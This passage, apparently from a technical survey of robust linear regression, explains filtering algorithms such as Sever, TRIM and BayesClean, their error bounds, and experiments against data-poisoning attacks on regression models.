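The number σ² + ‖θ*‖² is the variance of the labels, which a robust one-dimensional method can estimate. The other unknown, θ*, is the mean of the vectors. The mean of clean vectors therefore predicts their whole covariance matrix, and a mismatch is evidence of corruption. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues looks for such a mismatch:

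1. Compute a robust estimate s² of the label variance, and the ordinary mean b and covariance matrix of the vectors yx.
2. Subtract s²I + bbᵀ from the covariance matrix. Find the eigenvalue of the difference that is largest in absolute value, and its eigenvector v.
3. If this eigenvalue is at most a constant times s²ε log²(1/ε), return b.
4. Otherwise, choose a cut-off distance along v, delete every row whose vector lies beyond it, and go back to step 1.

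The filter sets its cut-off using the tails of clean data. The projection of yx onto any direction is a product of two Gaussian variables, so the share of clean points beyond a distance Ts falls exponentially in T. The filter uses a distance beyond which the sample has about twice as many points as clean data could have. Such a distance exists whenever the eigenvalue is too large, and most of the rows beyond it are corrupted. Each pass deletes at least one row, so the filter makes at most n passes.

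With about d/ε² rows, ignoring logarithms, the error is of order ε log(1/ε) times √(σ² + ‖θ*‖²). The square root is the standard deviation of the labels, which can be large even without noise. With one feature and σ = 0, θ* equals y/x in any clean row. Yet the values yx = θ*x² have standard deviation √2·|θ*|, and corrupted values within that spread can be hard to distinguish from clean ones.

### Why a known covariance removes the square root

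As shown earlier, corrupted points that add λ to the variance can shift the mean by about √(ελ). An analyst who knows the clean variance can keep λ much smaller than one who knows only an upper bound.

The adversary can delete clean rows, which limits how small the tolerated excess variance λ can be. Because the tails of yx are exponential, the most extreme ε share of clean points lies about log(1/ε) standard deviations from the mean. Deleting those points lowers the variance by order ε log²(1/ε), and corrupted points can then add that much back without raising the variance above normal. The filter must therefore tolerate an excess of that order. Setting λ to this order gives a shift of √(ε · ε log²(1/ε)) = ε log(1/ε).

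The gain is large only when ε is small. Ignoring constants, √ε is 0.22 at 5% corruption and ε log(1/ε) is 0.15. At 1% the two are 0.1 and 0.046, and at 0.01% they are 0.01 and 0.0009.

The covariance of the features enters through the gradients. For Gaussian features with covariance Σ and a candidate θ = θ* + u, the covariance matrix of the clean gradients is

(σ² + uᵀΣu)Σ + Σuuᵀ Σ.

An analyst who doesn't know Σ can't calculate this matrix. If the features vary less in some direction than the analyst believes, corrupted rows can add the missing variance without being detected.

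Light tails matter as much as the known covariance. Adil and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Depersin that also assumes a known covariance but requires only bounded fourth moments, and has error of order √ε.

### Subtracting the prediction and repeating

The plug-in estimate is also the first step of robust gradient descent from θ = 0, and further steps remove the dependence on ‖θ*‖. Suppose the first step returns an estimate θ at distance r from θ*. The next step replaces each label y with the residual y − ⟨x, θ⟩, computes a robust mean of the residual times the features, and adds it to θ. This is a robust gradient step with step size 1, because the vectors (y − ⟨x, θ⟩)x are the negative row gradients.

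For clean rows, the residuals follow a linear model with the same noise and with true parameter θ* − θ, so r takes the place of ‖θ*‖ in the error bound. With an exact gradient, a single step would land on θ*. All the remaining error comes from the robust mean:

r′ ≤ Cε log(1/ε) · √(σ² + r²),

where C is a constant. While r is much larger than σ, each round multiplies it by roughly Cε log(1/ε). After a number of rounds that grows with log ‖θ*‖, the error settles at order σε log(1/ε).

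Subtraction works because an adversary who controls an ε share of the rows leaves the others intact. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, study an adversary who may instead alter a share p of the entries in each column. One altered feature corrupts the prediction ⟨x, θ⟩ for its row, so a single subtraction can raise the share of bad labels from p to pd. With 100 features and p = 0.1%, that is a tenth of the rows. They prove that for p between roughly 2/d and 7/√d, any estimator can be wrong by order p√d‖θ*‖, even with unlimited data and no noise.

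### Using the same rows in every round

Using a fresh batch for each round would make the number of rows needed grow with log ‖θ*‖. Using one batch throughout avoids this, but the filter's conditions must then hold for every θ at once. In particular, the covariance of the clean gradients in the sample must be close to its expected value at every θ, which requires at least about d² rows.

A single clean row shows why. Its feature vector x₁ has length about √d. Let θ be the unit vector along x₁, and suppose that θ* = 0 and σ = 1. The row's residual is about −√d, so its gradient has length about √d · √d = d. The row therefore adds about d²/n to the average squared gradient in that direction, where the true variance is only 3. With d = 10,000 and 4 million rows, which is d/ε² for ε = 0.05, it adds about 25. A filter would treat this clean row's contribution as strong evidence of corruption.

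Diakonikolas and colleagues found that only rows with large residuals cause the trouble. In each round, their algorithm sets aside every row whose residual exceeds 6√(ln(1/ε)) robustly estimated standard deviations in magnitude. In the example, the cutoff is about 15, so the algorithm sets aside the troublesome row, whose residual is about −100. Capping the residuals limits each row's contribution to order d log(1/ε)/n, so a number of rows nearly proportional to d is enough to make the covariance accurate at every θ.

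At the end of the round, the algorithm restores the rows it set aside. A large residual at a poor θ is only weak evidence that a row is corrupted, so the rows set aside may include more clean rows than corrupted ones. Deleting them every round could use up the clean data. The algorithm permanently deletes rows only when a filter has shown that most of the rows it removes are corrupted.

### Starting from ordinary least squares

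Reusing the batch removes ‖θ*‖ from the number of rows, but the number of rounds still grows with log ‖θ*‖. The final version avoids this by starting each round from ordinary least squares, the very method that a few bad rows can ruin:

1. Fit ordinary least squares to the current rows, and call the result θ.
2. Estimate the standard deviation of the residuals from their interquartile range. If the mean squared residual is too large for a Gaussian with that spread, delete rows with extreme residuals and return to step 1.
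3. Set aside the rows with large residuals. Average the gradients of the remaining rows and let u be the direction of that average. If the features of the current rows have a variance noticeably above 1 along u, delete rows with extreme features in that direction and return to step 1.
4. Apply the covariance filter to the gradients of the remaining rows. If it deletes any, restore the rows set aside in step 3 and return to step 1.
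5. If no filter deletes anything, return θ.

At a least-squares fit, the average gradient over all the current rows is zero. The rows set aside are at most an ε share of the data, and the filters in steps 2 and 3 ensure that they hold only an ε log(1/ε) share, up to constants, of the total squared residual and a similarly small share of the squared features along u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these rows contribute little to the average gradient, so the average gradient of the remaining rows must also be close to zero.

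The filter in step 4 guarantees that this same average is close to the population gradient θ − θ*. Together, the two statements give r ≤ Cε log(1/ε) · √(σ² + r²), where r is the distance between θ and θ*. Although r appears on both sides, Cε log(1/ε) is small, so r is at most of order σε log(1/ε). For example, if Cε log(1/ε) is 0.1, r is at most 0.1005σ. The repeated subtraction would converge to the same bound.

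The size of θ* does not affect which rows this procedure deletes. Adding ⟨x, a⟩ to every label, for a fixed vector a, would move the least-squares fit by exactly a and leave all residuals unchanged, so the filters would delete the same rows. The number of rounds is at most the number of rows, because every round except the last deletes at least one row.

### The guarantee and the unavoidable error

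Given about d/ε² rows, up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm returns an estimate with error of order σε log(1/ε) in polynomial time. Even clean data would require about d/ε² rows to reach an error of σε, because the sampling error is about σ√(d/n). For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 rows before constants and logarithms, compared with 100,000 rows per batch for the halving estimator in robust gradient descent. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare their result with a 2017 algorithm by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which needs a number of rows quadratic in d and an upper bound on ‖θ*‖, and whose error grows with ‖θ*‖.

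The user supplies ε and a failure probability, but does not need to supply the noise level, a step size or a bound on ‖θ*‖. However, the published thresholds contain unspecified constants, which an implementer would have to tune.

No method can guarantee an error below order σε, even with unlimited data. Suppose there is one feature and the true slope is either 0 or δ. For small δ, the two resulting distributions of (x, y) differ in total variation by about δ/(πσ), which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Under Huber contamination, an adversary can make the two cases look identical whenever this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, δ can be about 0.165σ, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.08σ in one of the two cases.

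For Gaussian data, error of order σε is attainable. According to *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, the fit with the greatest regression depth, a counterpart of Tukey's median, achieves the optimal rate under Huber contamination. But Adil and colleagues note that computing an estimate this accurate by this method takes exponential time.

### Sub-Gaussian data: one more robust mean

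The covariance formula for yx depends on the fourth moments of the features, which the covariance determines if the features are Gaussian with mean zero. Other distributions with light tails and identity covariance can have quite different fourth moments. Suppose the coordinates of x are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and θ is wrong by r in its first coordinate. That error contributes r·x₁² = r to the first coordinate of every clean gradient, which adds no variance, whereas Gaussian features would add 2r². A filter calibrated to the Gaussian variance could therefore miss corrupted rows.

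Cherapanamjeri and colleagues avoid the problem by first computing a cruder estimate. They assume that the features have identity covariance and that both features and noise are sub-Gaussian (their tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's). They run robust gradient descent with step size 1 on a random subset of about d/ε rows and get within order σ√ε of θ*. They then subtract this estimate's predictions from the labels of the remaining rows, compute one more robust mean of the resulting residuals times the features, and add it to the estimate. This correction reduces the error to order σε log(1/ε).

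One step is enough because the fourth moments no longer matter. When r is at most of order σ√ε, they change the variance of the gradients by at most order r², and hence at most order σ²ε. This is less than the excess of order σ²ε log²(1/ε) that any such method must tolerate, so up to this tolerance the clean gradients have variance σ² in every direction.

The analyst doesn't need to know σ. The method weights each row, with a cap so that a few rows can't dominate, and chooses the weights that minimise the largest variance in any direction. That minimum is barely above σ², and the clean rows alone contribute nearly σ² in every direction, so the corrupted rows can add little variance.

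The total sample is again about d/ε² rows. For fixed ε, the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data, but the bound also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is 64 million at 5% corruption. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say that a better solver would reduce this factor to a logarithmic one. Their algorithm takes ‖θ*‖ as an input to set the number of descent steps, though the least-squares version for Gaussian data does not need it.

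### How accurately the covariance must be known

Whitening the features with an estimated covariance makes their covariance Σ only approximately the identity. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm keeps its guarantee if the variance of the whitened features is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε in every direction, and they state that the main algorithm also works with an approximate covariance. At 5% corruption, the basic algorithm's guarantee therefore requires the analyst to know the variance in every direction to within 5%.

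An error of this size is harmless because it is smaller than the excess variance the filter already tolerates. It also shifts the mean of yx from θ* to Σθ*, but this change is at most ε‖θ*‖, which is within the basic algorithm's error. The allowed error shrinks with ε, so the covariance must be known more accurately when less of the data is corrupted.

Σ is easy to estimate from a separate supply of clean, unlabelled rows, since the ordinary sample covariance of about d/ε² rows is accurate enough. If the adversary may have corrupted the features too, the known efficient method is to estimate Σ robustly first, which takes about d² rows.

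### The remaining logarithm

At 1% corruption, σε log(1/ε) is about 5 times the lower bound σε. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap for Huber contamination. Its method uses the same setting as the Gaussian algorithm and also needs d/ε² rows, up to logarithmic factors.

Their method uses the distribution of the features among rows with a given label instead of the product yx, whose heavy, asymmetric tails cause the loss. For y = a, this distribution is Gaussian with mean aθ*/(σ² + ‖θ*‖²), a multiple of θ*. An earlier algorithm first reduces the remaining parameter to order σε log(1/ε), which makes this Gaussian almost spherical. The new method then picks a random narrow interval of labels, keeps the rows whose labels fall in it, robustly estimates the mean of their features and rescales the result. The random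 choice prevents the adversary from concentrating corrupted rows in the interval.

The mean estimator's error must also be of order ε. To achieve this, the estimator filters along many nearly perpendicular directions at once, because a Gaussian vector's combined length over many directions is more predictable than its length along one. It then searches the few directions where excess variance remains by brute force, using medians.

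This approach depends on Gaussian data. For arbitrary sub-Gaussian distributions, no estimator can achieve an error of order ε, even for a mean in one dimension. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that their regression rate is within a factor √(log(1/ε)) of the best possible for sub-Gaussian data.

Under strong contamination, the lowest error of any polynomial-time method is still of order σε log(1/ε) in a comparison of algorithms for Gaussian data that Adil and colleagues published in May 2026. For the simpler problem of estimating a Gaussian mean, lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, suggest that the error of every efficient method must exceed the optimal error by a factor of √(log(1/ε)) against a strong adversary.

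## Sever: fit first, then filter the gradients

The final version of the Gaussian algorithm fits least squares first and then uses the gradients at the fit to find corrupted rows. Sever works in the same order, but it needs neither Gaussian features nor a known covariance, and it works with many loss functions besides squared error. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (*Sever*, 2019) designed it as an add-on that deletes suspect rows between runs of the user's existing fitting software. They developed it in 2018, independently of the robust gradient descent of Prasad and colleagues.

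### The algorithm

The user supplies a fitting method and a number s, whose square is an upper bound on the variance of the clean gradients in any direction. Sever then runs as follows:

1. Fit the model to the current rows. For linear regression, ordinary least squares will do.
2. Compute every row's gradient at the fitted θ, and subtract the average of these gradients from each.
3. Put the centred gradients into a matrix, one per row, and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the gradients vary most.
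4. Give each row a score, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the average score is at most a constant times s², return θ and stop.
6. Otherwise, draw a threshold T uniformly between 0 and the largest score. Delete every row whose score is at least T, and go back to step 1.

Steps 2 to 6 apply one pass of the filter for robust mean estimation to the gradients, so each row's chance of deletion is again proportional to its score. The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of s, but the proof requires comparing the average score with a multiple of s². *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) restates the algorithm for linear regression using the average score and s².

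In the earlier example with 95 clean rows and five corrupted ones, the least-squares slope is −1.36 instead of 2. At that slope each clean row has gradient −3.36 and each corrupted row has gradient 63.9, so the scores are 11.3 and 4,079. The average score, 215, is far too high for any sensible s. A uniform threshold between 0 and 4,079 exceeds 11.3 with probability 99.7%, in which case Sever deletes only the five corrupted rows. The second fit has slope 2, all gradients are zero, and the algorithm stops. In the remaining 0.3% of cases Sever deletes every row, but only because all the clean rows in this artificial example have the same score.

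### Why filtering at the fit is enough

Robust gradient descent needs an accurate gradient at every step, whereas Sever first fits all the data, however badly the corrupted rows distort the result, and checks the gradients only at that fit. This works because the average gradient at a fit is zero. If the fit is wrong, the clean rows have a nonzero average gradient, which the corrupted rows must cancel. Since the corrupted rows are only an ε share of the data, their average gradient must be (1 − ε)/ε times as long as that of the clean rows. At 5% corruption the factor is 19, as in the example, where 63.9 is 19 times 3.36. Gradients this long that point the same way inflate the variance, unless the clean average is small.

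The proof first shows that whenever the filter deletes rows at a fit, it deletes at least as many corrupted rows as clean ones on average. The filter deletes rows only if the average score is above about 12s². The expected number of deletions in any group is proportional to the group's total score, so it is enough to show that the corrupted rows have at least half of the total score. Along v, the remaining clean gradients have variance at most 2s². If their mean is within 2s of the overall mean, their average score is at most 6s², which is at most half the overall average. If their mean is farther away, the corrupted gradients must lie much farther out on the other side to balance it, and squaring the distances gives them the larger total score.

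The number of corrupted rows remaining plus the number of clean rows deleted therefore starts at no more than εn and does not grow on average. With probability at least 9/10, this sum never exceeds 10εn, so Sever deletes at most 11εn rows. The argument also requires at least two thirds of the rows to remain, which limits ε to about 3% with these constants.

If the filter deletes nothing, the average gradient of the current rows is within order s√ε of the population gradient, as in robust mean estimation. That average is zero because θ is the fit to those rows, so the population gradient at θ is at most of order s√ε.

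### The general theorem

The theorem allows strong contamination and requires two conditions. Some set of uncorrupted rows, containing at least a 1 − ε share of the data, must satisfy both at every permitted value of θ:

- The variance of the gradients in this set is at most s² in every direction.
- The average gradient in this set is within s√ε of the population gradient.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a θ at which the population gradient is at most of order s√ε, plus any error γ that the fitting method leaves in its average gradient. The dimension d does not appear in the bound. If the user restricts θ to a set and the fit lies on its boundary, the guarantee covers only the directions that stay inside the set.

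For a convex loss, a small gradient implies a nearly minimal loss. If the permitted set has radius R, the excess loss is at most of order s√ε·R when the fit is exact. If the loss also has curvature of at least m in every direction, the excess is of order s²ε/m, which depends on R only through s. The theorem also covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but for these a small gradient does not by itself imply a good model.

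The conditions must hold at every θ because the adversary influences which θ the fit returns. Because they hold at every θ, Sever can use the same rows for every fit, whereas the proof for robust gradient descent requires a fresh batch at each step.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse gradient descent with a robust mean at every step, and they prove a similar guarantee under a weaker condition, in which the set of good rows may differ from one θ to another. They prefer Sever in practice because a pass of the filter takes more computation than a gradient step, and few passes deleted anything when they filtered continually. Sever usually needed only a constant number of fits, and each fit could use an optimised library. Sever saves even more computation with stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few rows per step, because a robust mean has to process the whole dataset every time.

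### What the theorem gives for linear regression

The regression corollary assumes that the noise is independent of the features, with mean zero and variance at most σ², and that the features have bounded fourth moments. The halving estimator needs stronger moment conditions.

With the largest eigenvalue of Σ scaled to 1, the earlier variance bound makes s of order σ + r√C, where C is the fourth-moment constant and r is the greatest possible distance between the fit and θ*. A single run of Sever over a large ball of parameters therefore gives a poor guarantee, so the proof uses several runs, each over a smaller ball around the previous estimate. The radius at least halves after each run until it reaches the final error, so the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the starting radius.

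This works if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least a constant times √(Cε). In terms of the condition number κ, the corrupted share must be below a constant divided by Cκ², so Sever's guarantee depends on κ in the same way as robust gradient descent's. The final parameter error is of order κ(σ√ε + ε). For well-conditioned features and noise of variance 1, this is the √ε rate in the paper's summary of the result.

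That summary leaves out the lower bound on the eigenvalues, which the full theorem needs to bound the parameter error. For ill-conditioned features, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an alternative that assumes only that θ* has length at most R. It bounds the excess squared loss by order √ε(σR + √ε·R + √C·R²). For fixed R and σ, this bound shrinks like √ε, compared with ε under the eigenvalue condition.

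The corollary requires about d⁵/ε² rows. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is 10¹², compared with about 10,000 for the Gaussian algorithm before constants and logarithms. The fifth power comes from how the proof controls fourth moments in all directions at once. The proof first sets aside rows whose feature vectors are longer than about √d/ε^(1/4), so the fourth power of any remaining projection can still be on the order of d²/ε. To keep the sample's fourth moments within a constant of the true ones, it then estimates the probability of every half-space to within ε/d². A standard uniform bound needs about d divided by the square of that accuracy, or d⁵/ε² rows. The next section describes a sharper Sever-style regression algorithm that needs far fewer.

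### From the theorem to the experiments

Nobody can compute s from corrupted data without further assumptions. Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, object that the method offers no practical way to tune s.

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by replacing steps 5 and 6 with a fixed number of rounds, each deleting the share p of rows with the highest scores. For regression they used four rounds with p = ε/2, so Sever removed about twice as many rows as the attacker had added. This version needs ε instead of s. It also loses the certificate, because it stops whether or not the variance is normal. It deletes the same number of rows from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one.

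The experiments used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The researchers chose the penalty on clean data and then kept it fixed. They used two datasets:

- **Synthetic data:** 5,000 training rows and 100 test rows, with 500 independent standard Gaussian features and noise of standard deviation 0.1.
- **Drug discovery data:** 3,084 training rows and 1,000 test rows from the ChEMBL database, with 410 features for predicting protein activity.

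Both datasets are far too small for the theorem. For the synthetic data, d² alone is 250,000, and the earlier argument about a single clean row shows that the variance condition cannot hold at every θ with many fewer rows than d². The experiments therefore test the idea behind Sever, not its guarantee. They also test a weaker adversary than the theorem allows, since the attacker only added rows and deleted none.

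### An attack that drives the fit to zero

The attack makes ridge regression return θ = 0, so the model always predicts zero. At θ = 0, the gradient of a clean row is −yx. The attacker chooses two numbers, a and b, and divides the sum of yx over all clean rows by a times the number of corrupted rows. Every corrupted row gets the resulting vector as its features and −b as its label. When a = b, the corrupted gradients add up to the sum of yx and cancel the clean ones. The ridge penalty also has zero gradient at θ = 0, so ridge regression returns that value. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned a and b separately to evade particular defences, and added a little Gaussian noise to each corrupted row to increase the damage.

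A rough calculation shows why these rows are hard to find one at a time. Suppose that θ* has length 1, a = b = 1, and the attacker adds 500 rows to the 5,000 synthetic ones. The corrupted feature vector is then about 10θ*, and the scores at θ = 0 are approximately as follows:

| Quantity | Average clean row | Corrupted row |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the feature vector | 22 | 10 |
| Squared prediction error | 1 | 1 |
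| Length of the gradient | 18 | 10 |
| Squared component of the gradient along v | 3 | 100 |

The corrupted rows look ordinary or even unusually harmless by the first three measures. Only the last measure, Sever's score, separates them from the clean rows, because the corrupted gradients all point the same way while the clean ones scatter over 500 dimensions.

The attack is hard to detect only if it uses enough corrupted rows. In each corrupted row, the length of the feature vector times the size of the label must equal the clean sum's length divided by the number of corrupted rows. This product is about 10 with 500 corrupted rows and 50 with 100. With 100 rows, the label would have to be about −2.3 for the features to have an ordinary length. This probably explains why the researchers could generate successful attacks on the synthetic data only when more than roughly 2% of the rows were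 corrupted. On the drug data they needed about 5%.

### Results against six baselines

The researchers compared Sever with six baselines. One used no defence. Four followed the same schedule as Sever but scored rows by the distance of their features from the mean, by their loss, by the length of their gradient, or by the distance of their gradient from the average gradient. The sixth was RANSAC, for which they reported the best test error that any of its fits achieved. This favoured RANSAC, because a real user could not know that error. The researchers ran each defence three times with fresh attack points and took the median error.

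On the drug data with 10% corruption, Sever had a mean squared test error of 1.42. The baselines ranged from 1.51 to 2.33, and ridge regression on clean data had 1.23. Sever's error was thus 0.19 above the clean-data error, compared with 0.28 for the best baseline. Sever had a clear advantage once the corrupted share passed about 1.5% on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. It also did better than the baselines in a separate experiment on spam classification.

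Most of the baselines did worse than no defence. The corrupted rows looked typical on the baselines' measures, so these defences deleted mainly clean rows and increased the corrupted share. At low corruption on the drug data, however, every method had a lower error than the clean-data error. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers in the original dataset, which all the defences removed.

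The researchers also searched for values of a and b that would increase Sever's error as much as possible on the drug data, and the error stayed relatively small. This is useful evidence, because a defence can easily look good against attacks aimed at its rivals. But the search varied only two parameters of one kind of attack, in which all the corrupted rows are nearly identical and so create a single strong direction that Sever can detect. An attacker who spread the rows over several directions might do more damage.

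### When clean data have a few dominant directions

Sever assumes that the clean gradients have no direction of very large variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues say this appeared to hold in their datasets, but that real data commonly have a few large singular values and many small ones. They leave to future work a version of Sever that could handle such data.

The difficulty follows from the guarantee. Near θ*, the variance of the clean gradients along a unit vector u is about σ² times the variance of the features along u. Suppose σ = 1 and the features have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in all others. The user must then set s to at least 10. If 5% of the rows are corrupted, they can shift the average gradient in any other direction by about s√ε = 2.2 before the gradient variance there exceeds that of the dominant direction. If the features had variance 1 in every direction, the shift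 would be 0.22. The fixed schedule does no better, because its top singular vector points along the dominant direction, so the rows it deletes are clean.

Whitening would help, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of Σ. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest learning a representation with many nearly independent, predictive features, perhaps from a dataset known to be clean.

### TRIM and the first attacks on regression

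Security researchers were testing defences for poisoned regression at the same time. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of the problem. Its strongest attack adds rows to the training data and adjusts their features and labels by gradient ascent, within the range of the clean data, to maximise the model's error. The researchers tested it on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with 4% to 20% of the rows poisoned. In the worst case, it multiplied the mean squared error by 155.7. Poisoning 20% of the rows changed the warfarin dose predicted by a LASSO model (least squares with a penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients) by a median of 139%.

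Their defence, TRIM, fits a model to a subset of the rows, keeps the rows with the smallest errors, and refits until the selection stops changing. The user must choose how many rows to keep. In most of the experiments TRIM's error was within 1% of that of an unpoisoned model, while Huber regression and RANSAC sometimes did worse than no defence. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, at 20% poisoning, TRIM's error on a large subset of the clean rows is at most about 1.25 times the best possible. But the proof assumes that TRIM finds the best subset, and the algorithm may stop at a worse one.

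One method tested in the study, by Chen and colleagues, assumes sub-Gaussian features with identity covariance. On the real datasets, which need not satisfy that assumption, its error was up to 63,087 times that of an undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues could robustly rescale the features to equal variance, but removing the correlations would have required a robust inverse of the covariance matrix, which they did not pursue.

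They did not test Sever. Diakonikolas and colleagues did not test TRIM, but their attack defeated a loss baseline that uses the same signal as TRIM. Later security papers took TRIM as the standard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls it the state of the art, and *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) reports a stronger attack and a rival defence, Proda. Proda fits models to many small random groups of rows, refits each on the rows that it predicts best, and keeps the refitted model with the lowest error.

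### Independent tests of Sever

In an early test, Osama and colleagues drew 40 rows with ten features and gave about 20% of the rows heavy-tailed label noise. Sever's errors were little more than half those of least squares, and about equal to those of their own method, which gives less weight to rows with high loss. Both methods used 40% as an upper bound on the corrupted share. The test suggests that Sever can tolerate a large overestimate of ε when the outliers are random, but it provides little evidence about poisoning because no attacker chose the outliers. *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (2021) also provides little evidence about poisoning. It reuses the drug discovery data to compare other robust regressions, but corrupts only the labels, multiplying randomly chosen ones by −100.

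Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attack maximises the model's error minus a penalty for being conspicuous. The penalty draws the poisoned rows towards the edges of a band extending one residual standard deviation either side of the clean regression line. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two aims, where 1 means pure damage and values near 0 favour stealth. The attacker knows the training data but not the defence. The researchers tested Sever, TRIM, Huber regression and other defences on four real datasets with 13 to 88 features, raising the poisoned share in steps from 0% to 45%.

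Sever, TRIM and Proda mostly helped when the poisoned share was low, but they became less effective as it rose and often ended up worse than no defence. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences made the model worse. Those attacks did less damage to an undefended model, so deleting many clean rows could easily hurt the model more than removing the poison helped it.

These results do not contradict Sever's theorem, which covers only small ε. At a fit, the average corrupted gradient is 19 times as long as the average clean one when ε is 5%, but only 4 times as long at 20% and 1.5 times at 40%. At these lower ratios, the scatter of the clean gradients can hide the corrupted ones. The test also made the defences delete 40% of the rows, whatever share was poisoned, to make them strong against attacks of up to 45%. At 5% poisoning, even a perfect ranking would therefore delete more than a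 third of the clean rows. The version of Sever with a variance threshold might have stopped much earlier, but the user would have had to know s. The test is thus fair to Sever as people can run it without knowing ε, and it shows how much the method depends on ε.

TRIM has trouble when a large share of the rows is poisoned, even if it is given the exact number of poisoned rows. In a one-feature example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM began to miss poisoned rows when they made up about 24% of the data. They think the fit had moved so far towards the poisoned rows by then that the clean rows had the larger errors.

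Their own defence, BayesClean, needs no estimate of the poisoned share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression and rejects rows whose labels fall outside a band around the predictions. Poisoned rows that disagree with the clean ones increase the estimated noise, which widens the band. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoned shares and better than most above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. It has experimental support but no error bound like Sever's. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted rows, also did well on three of the four datasets, which suggests even a little clean data can be useful.

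The structure of the corruption can matter as much as its amount. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) tests Huber regression and trimmed least squares on models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem. When the label errors were random, both methods beat all the others. When each corrupted label was shifted by a fixed amount in the direction most likely to change the final decision, both did much worse than ordinary unweighted training, even though the trimming method was given the true corrupted share. Both methods identify corruption by large residuals, which the shifted labels did not produce.

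## Unknown covariance with few samples: fast algorithms and the price of ill-conditioned features

Whitening requires a reliable estimate of Σ, and the standard efficient methods for computing one from corrupted rows need about d² rows, or a million for 1,000 features. Several faster algorithms never estimate Σ. They accept features with any covariance matrix, and some need a number of rows nearly proportional to d, but their guarantees get worse as the condition number κ grows. All the bounds below assume the user has rescaled the features so that the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ.

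### Row weights from a semidefinite program

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues run gradient descent with a robust estimate of the gradient at every step. This algorithm produces their crude first estimate for sub-Gaussian data, described earlier, but it requires only features with bounded fourth moments and independent noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². It allows strong contamination.

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient gᵢ of every row at the current θ. It then chooses weights s₁, …, sₙ that make the largest eigenvalue of

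s₁g₁g₁ᵀ + s₂g₂g₂ᵀ + … + sₙgₙgₙᵀ

as small as possible. This eigenvalue is the largest weighted mean square of the gradients along any direction. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1, and not exceed 1/((1 − 10ε)n), so they can ignore at most a 10ε share of the rows. The weighted average of the gradients is the gradient estimate, and the algorithm subtracts it from θ.

A problem of this form is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, so a solver can approximate the best weights to any desired accuracy. Unlike the filter, the program has no threshold, so the user doesn't need to know how widely the clean gradients scatter.

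To see why the estimate is accurate, let r be the parameter error of the current θ. Suppose that a set S of clean rows contains at least a 1 − 5ε share of the data and meets two conditions:

- Its average gradient is within order √ε(σ + r) of the population gradient.
- The mean square of its gradients is at most of order σ² + r² in every direction.

Equal weights on S satisfy the constraints, so the best weights give a top eigenvalue no larger than equal weights do. The two weightings agree on all but about a 15ε share of the total weight. Because the mean square is bounded under both weightings, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that changing that share shifts the average by at most order √ε(σ + r).

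The gradient estimate therefore meets the oracle condition of Prasad and colleagues, with α = C√ε and β = Cσ√ε for some constant C. As before, α must be below the smallest eigenvalue, which is 1/κ here, so ε must be below a constant divided by κ². After about κ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, the parameter error settles at order σκ√ε.

### Why d/ε rows are enough

The algorithm needs about d/ε rows, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 rows, compared with 100,000 per batch for the halving estimator. No algorithm could reach this accuracy with significantly fewer rows, because even with d/ε clean rows the sampling error alone is about σ√ε.

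Because the algorithm uses the same rows at every step, the proof must show that a good set S exists for every θ at once. Taking S to be all the clean rows fails when there are many fewer than d² rows. The proof would have to bound the average of ⟨x, u⟩²⟨x, v⟩² over the clean rows for all unit vectors u and v, where u is the direction of θ − θ*. But as in the earlier example, a single clean row adds about d²/n to this average when u and v both point along its features.

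Cherapanamjeri and colleagues avoid this by choosing a different S for each θ. When u points along a row's features, S leaves that row out. S leaves out only a small share of the rows for any one direction, even though the rows left out across all directions may include almost every row. The algorithm needs S to exist but doesn't have to find it, because the best weights do at least as well as equal weights on S.

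Because the features have bounded fourth moments, the fraction of rows with |⟨x, u⟩| above a cut of order ε^(−1/4) is at most a small multiple of ε. The same holds for v. Among the rows below the cut in both directions, each product ⟨x, u⟩²⟨x, v⟩² is at most of order 1/ε. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average of bounded terms can differ from its mean, then shows that the average of these products stays below a constant except with probability exp(−cnε), where c is a small constant. A grid fine enough to represent all pairs of directions has about exp(d) points, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so about d/ε rows are enough for the bound to hold at every grid point.

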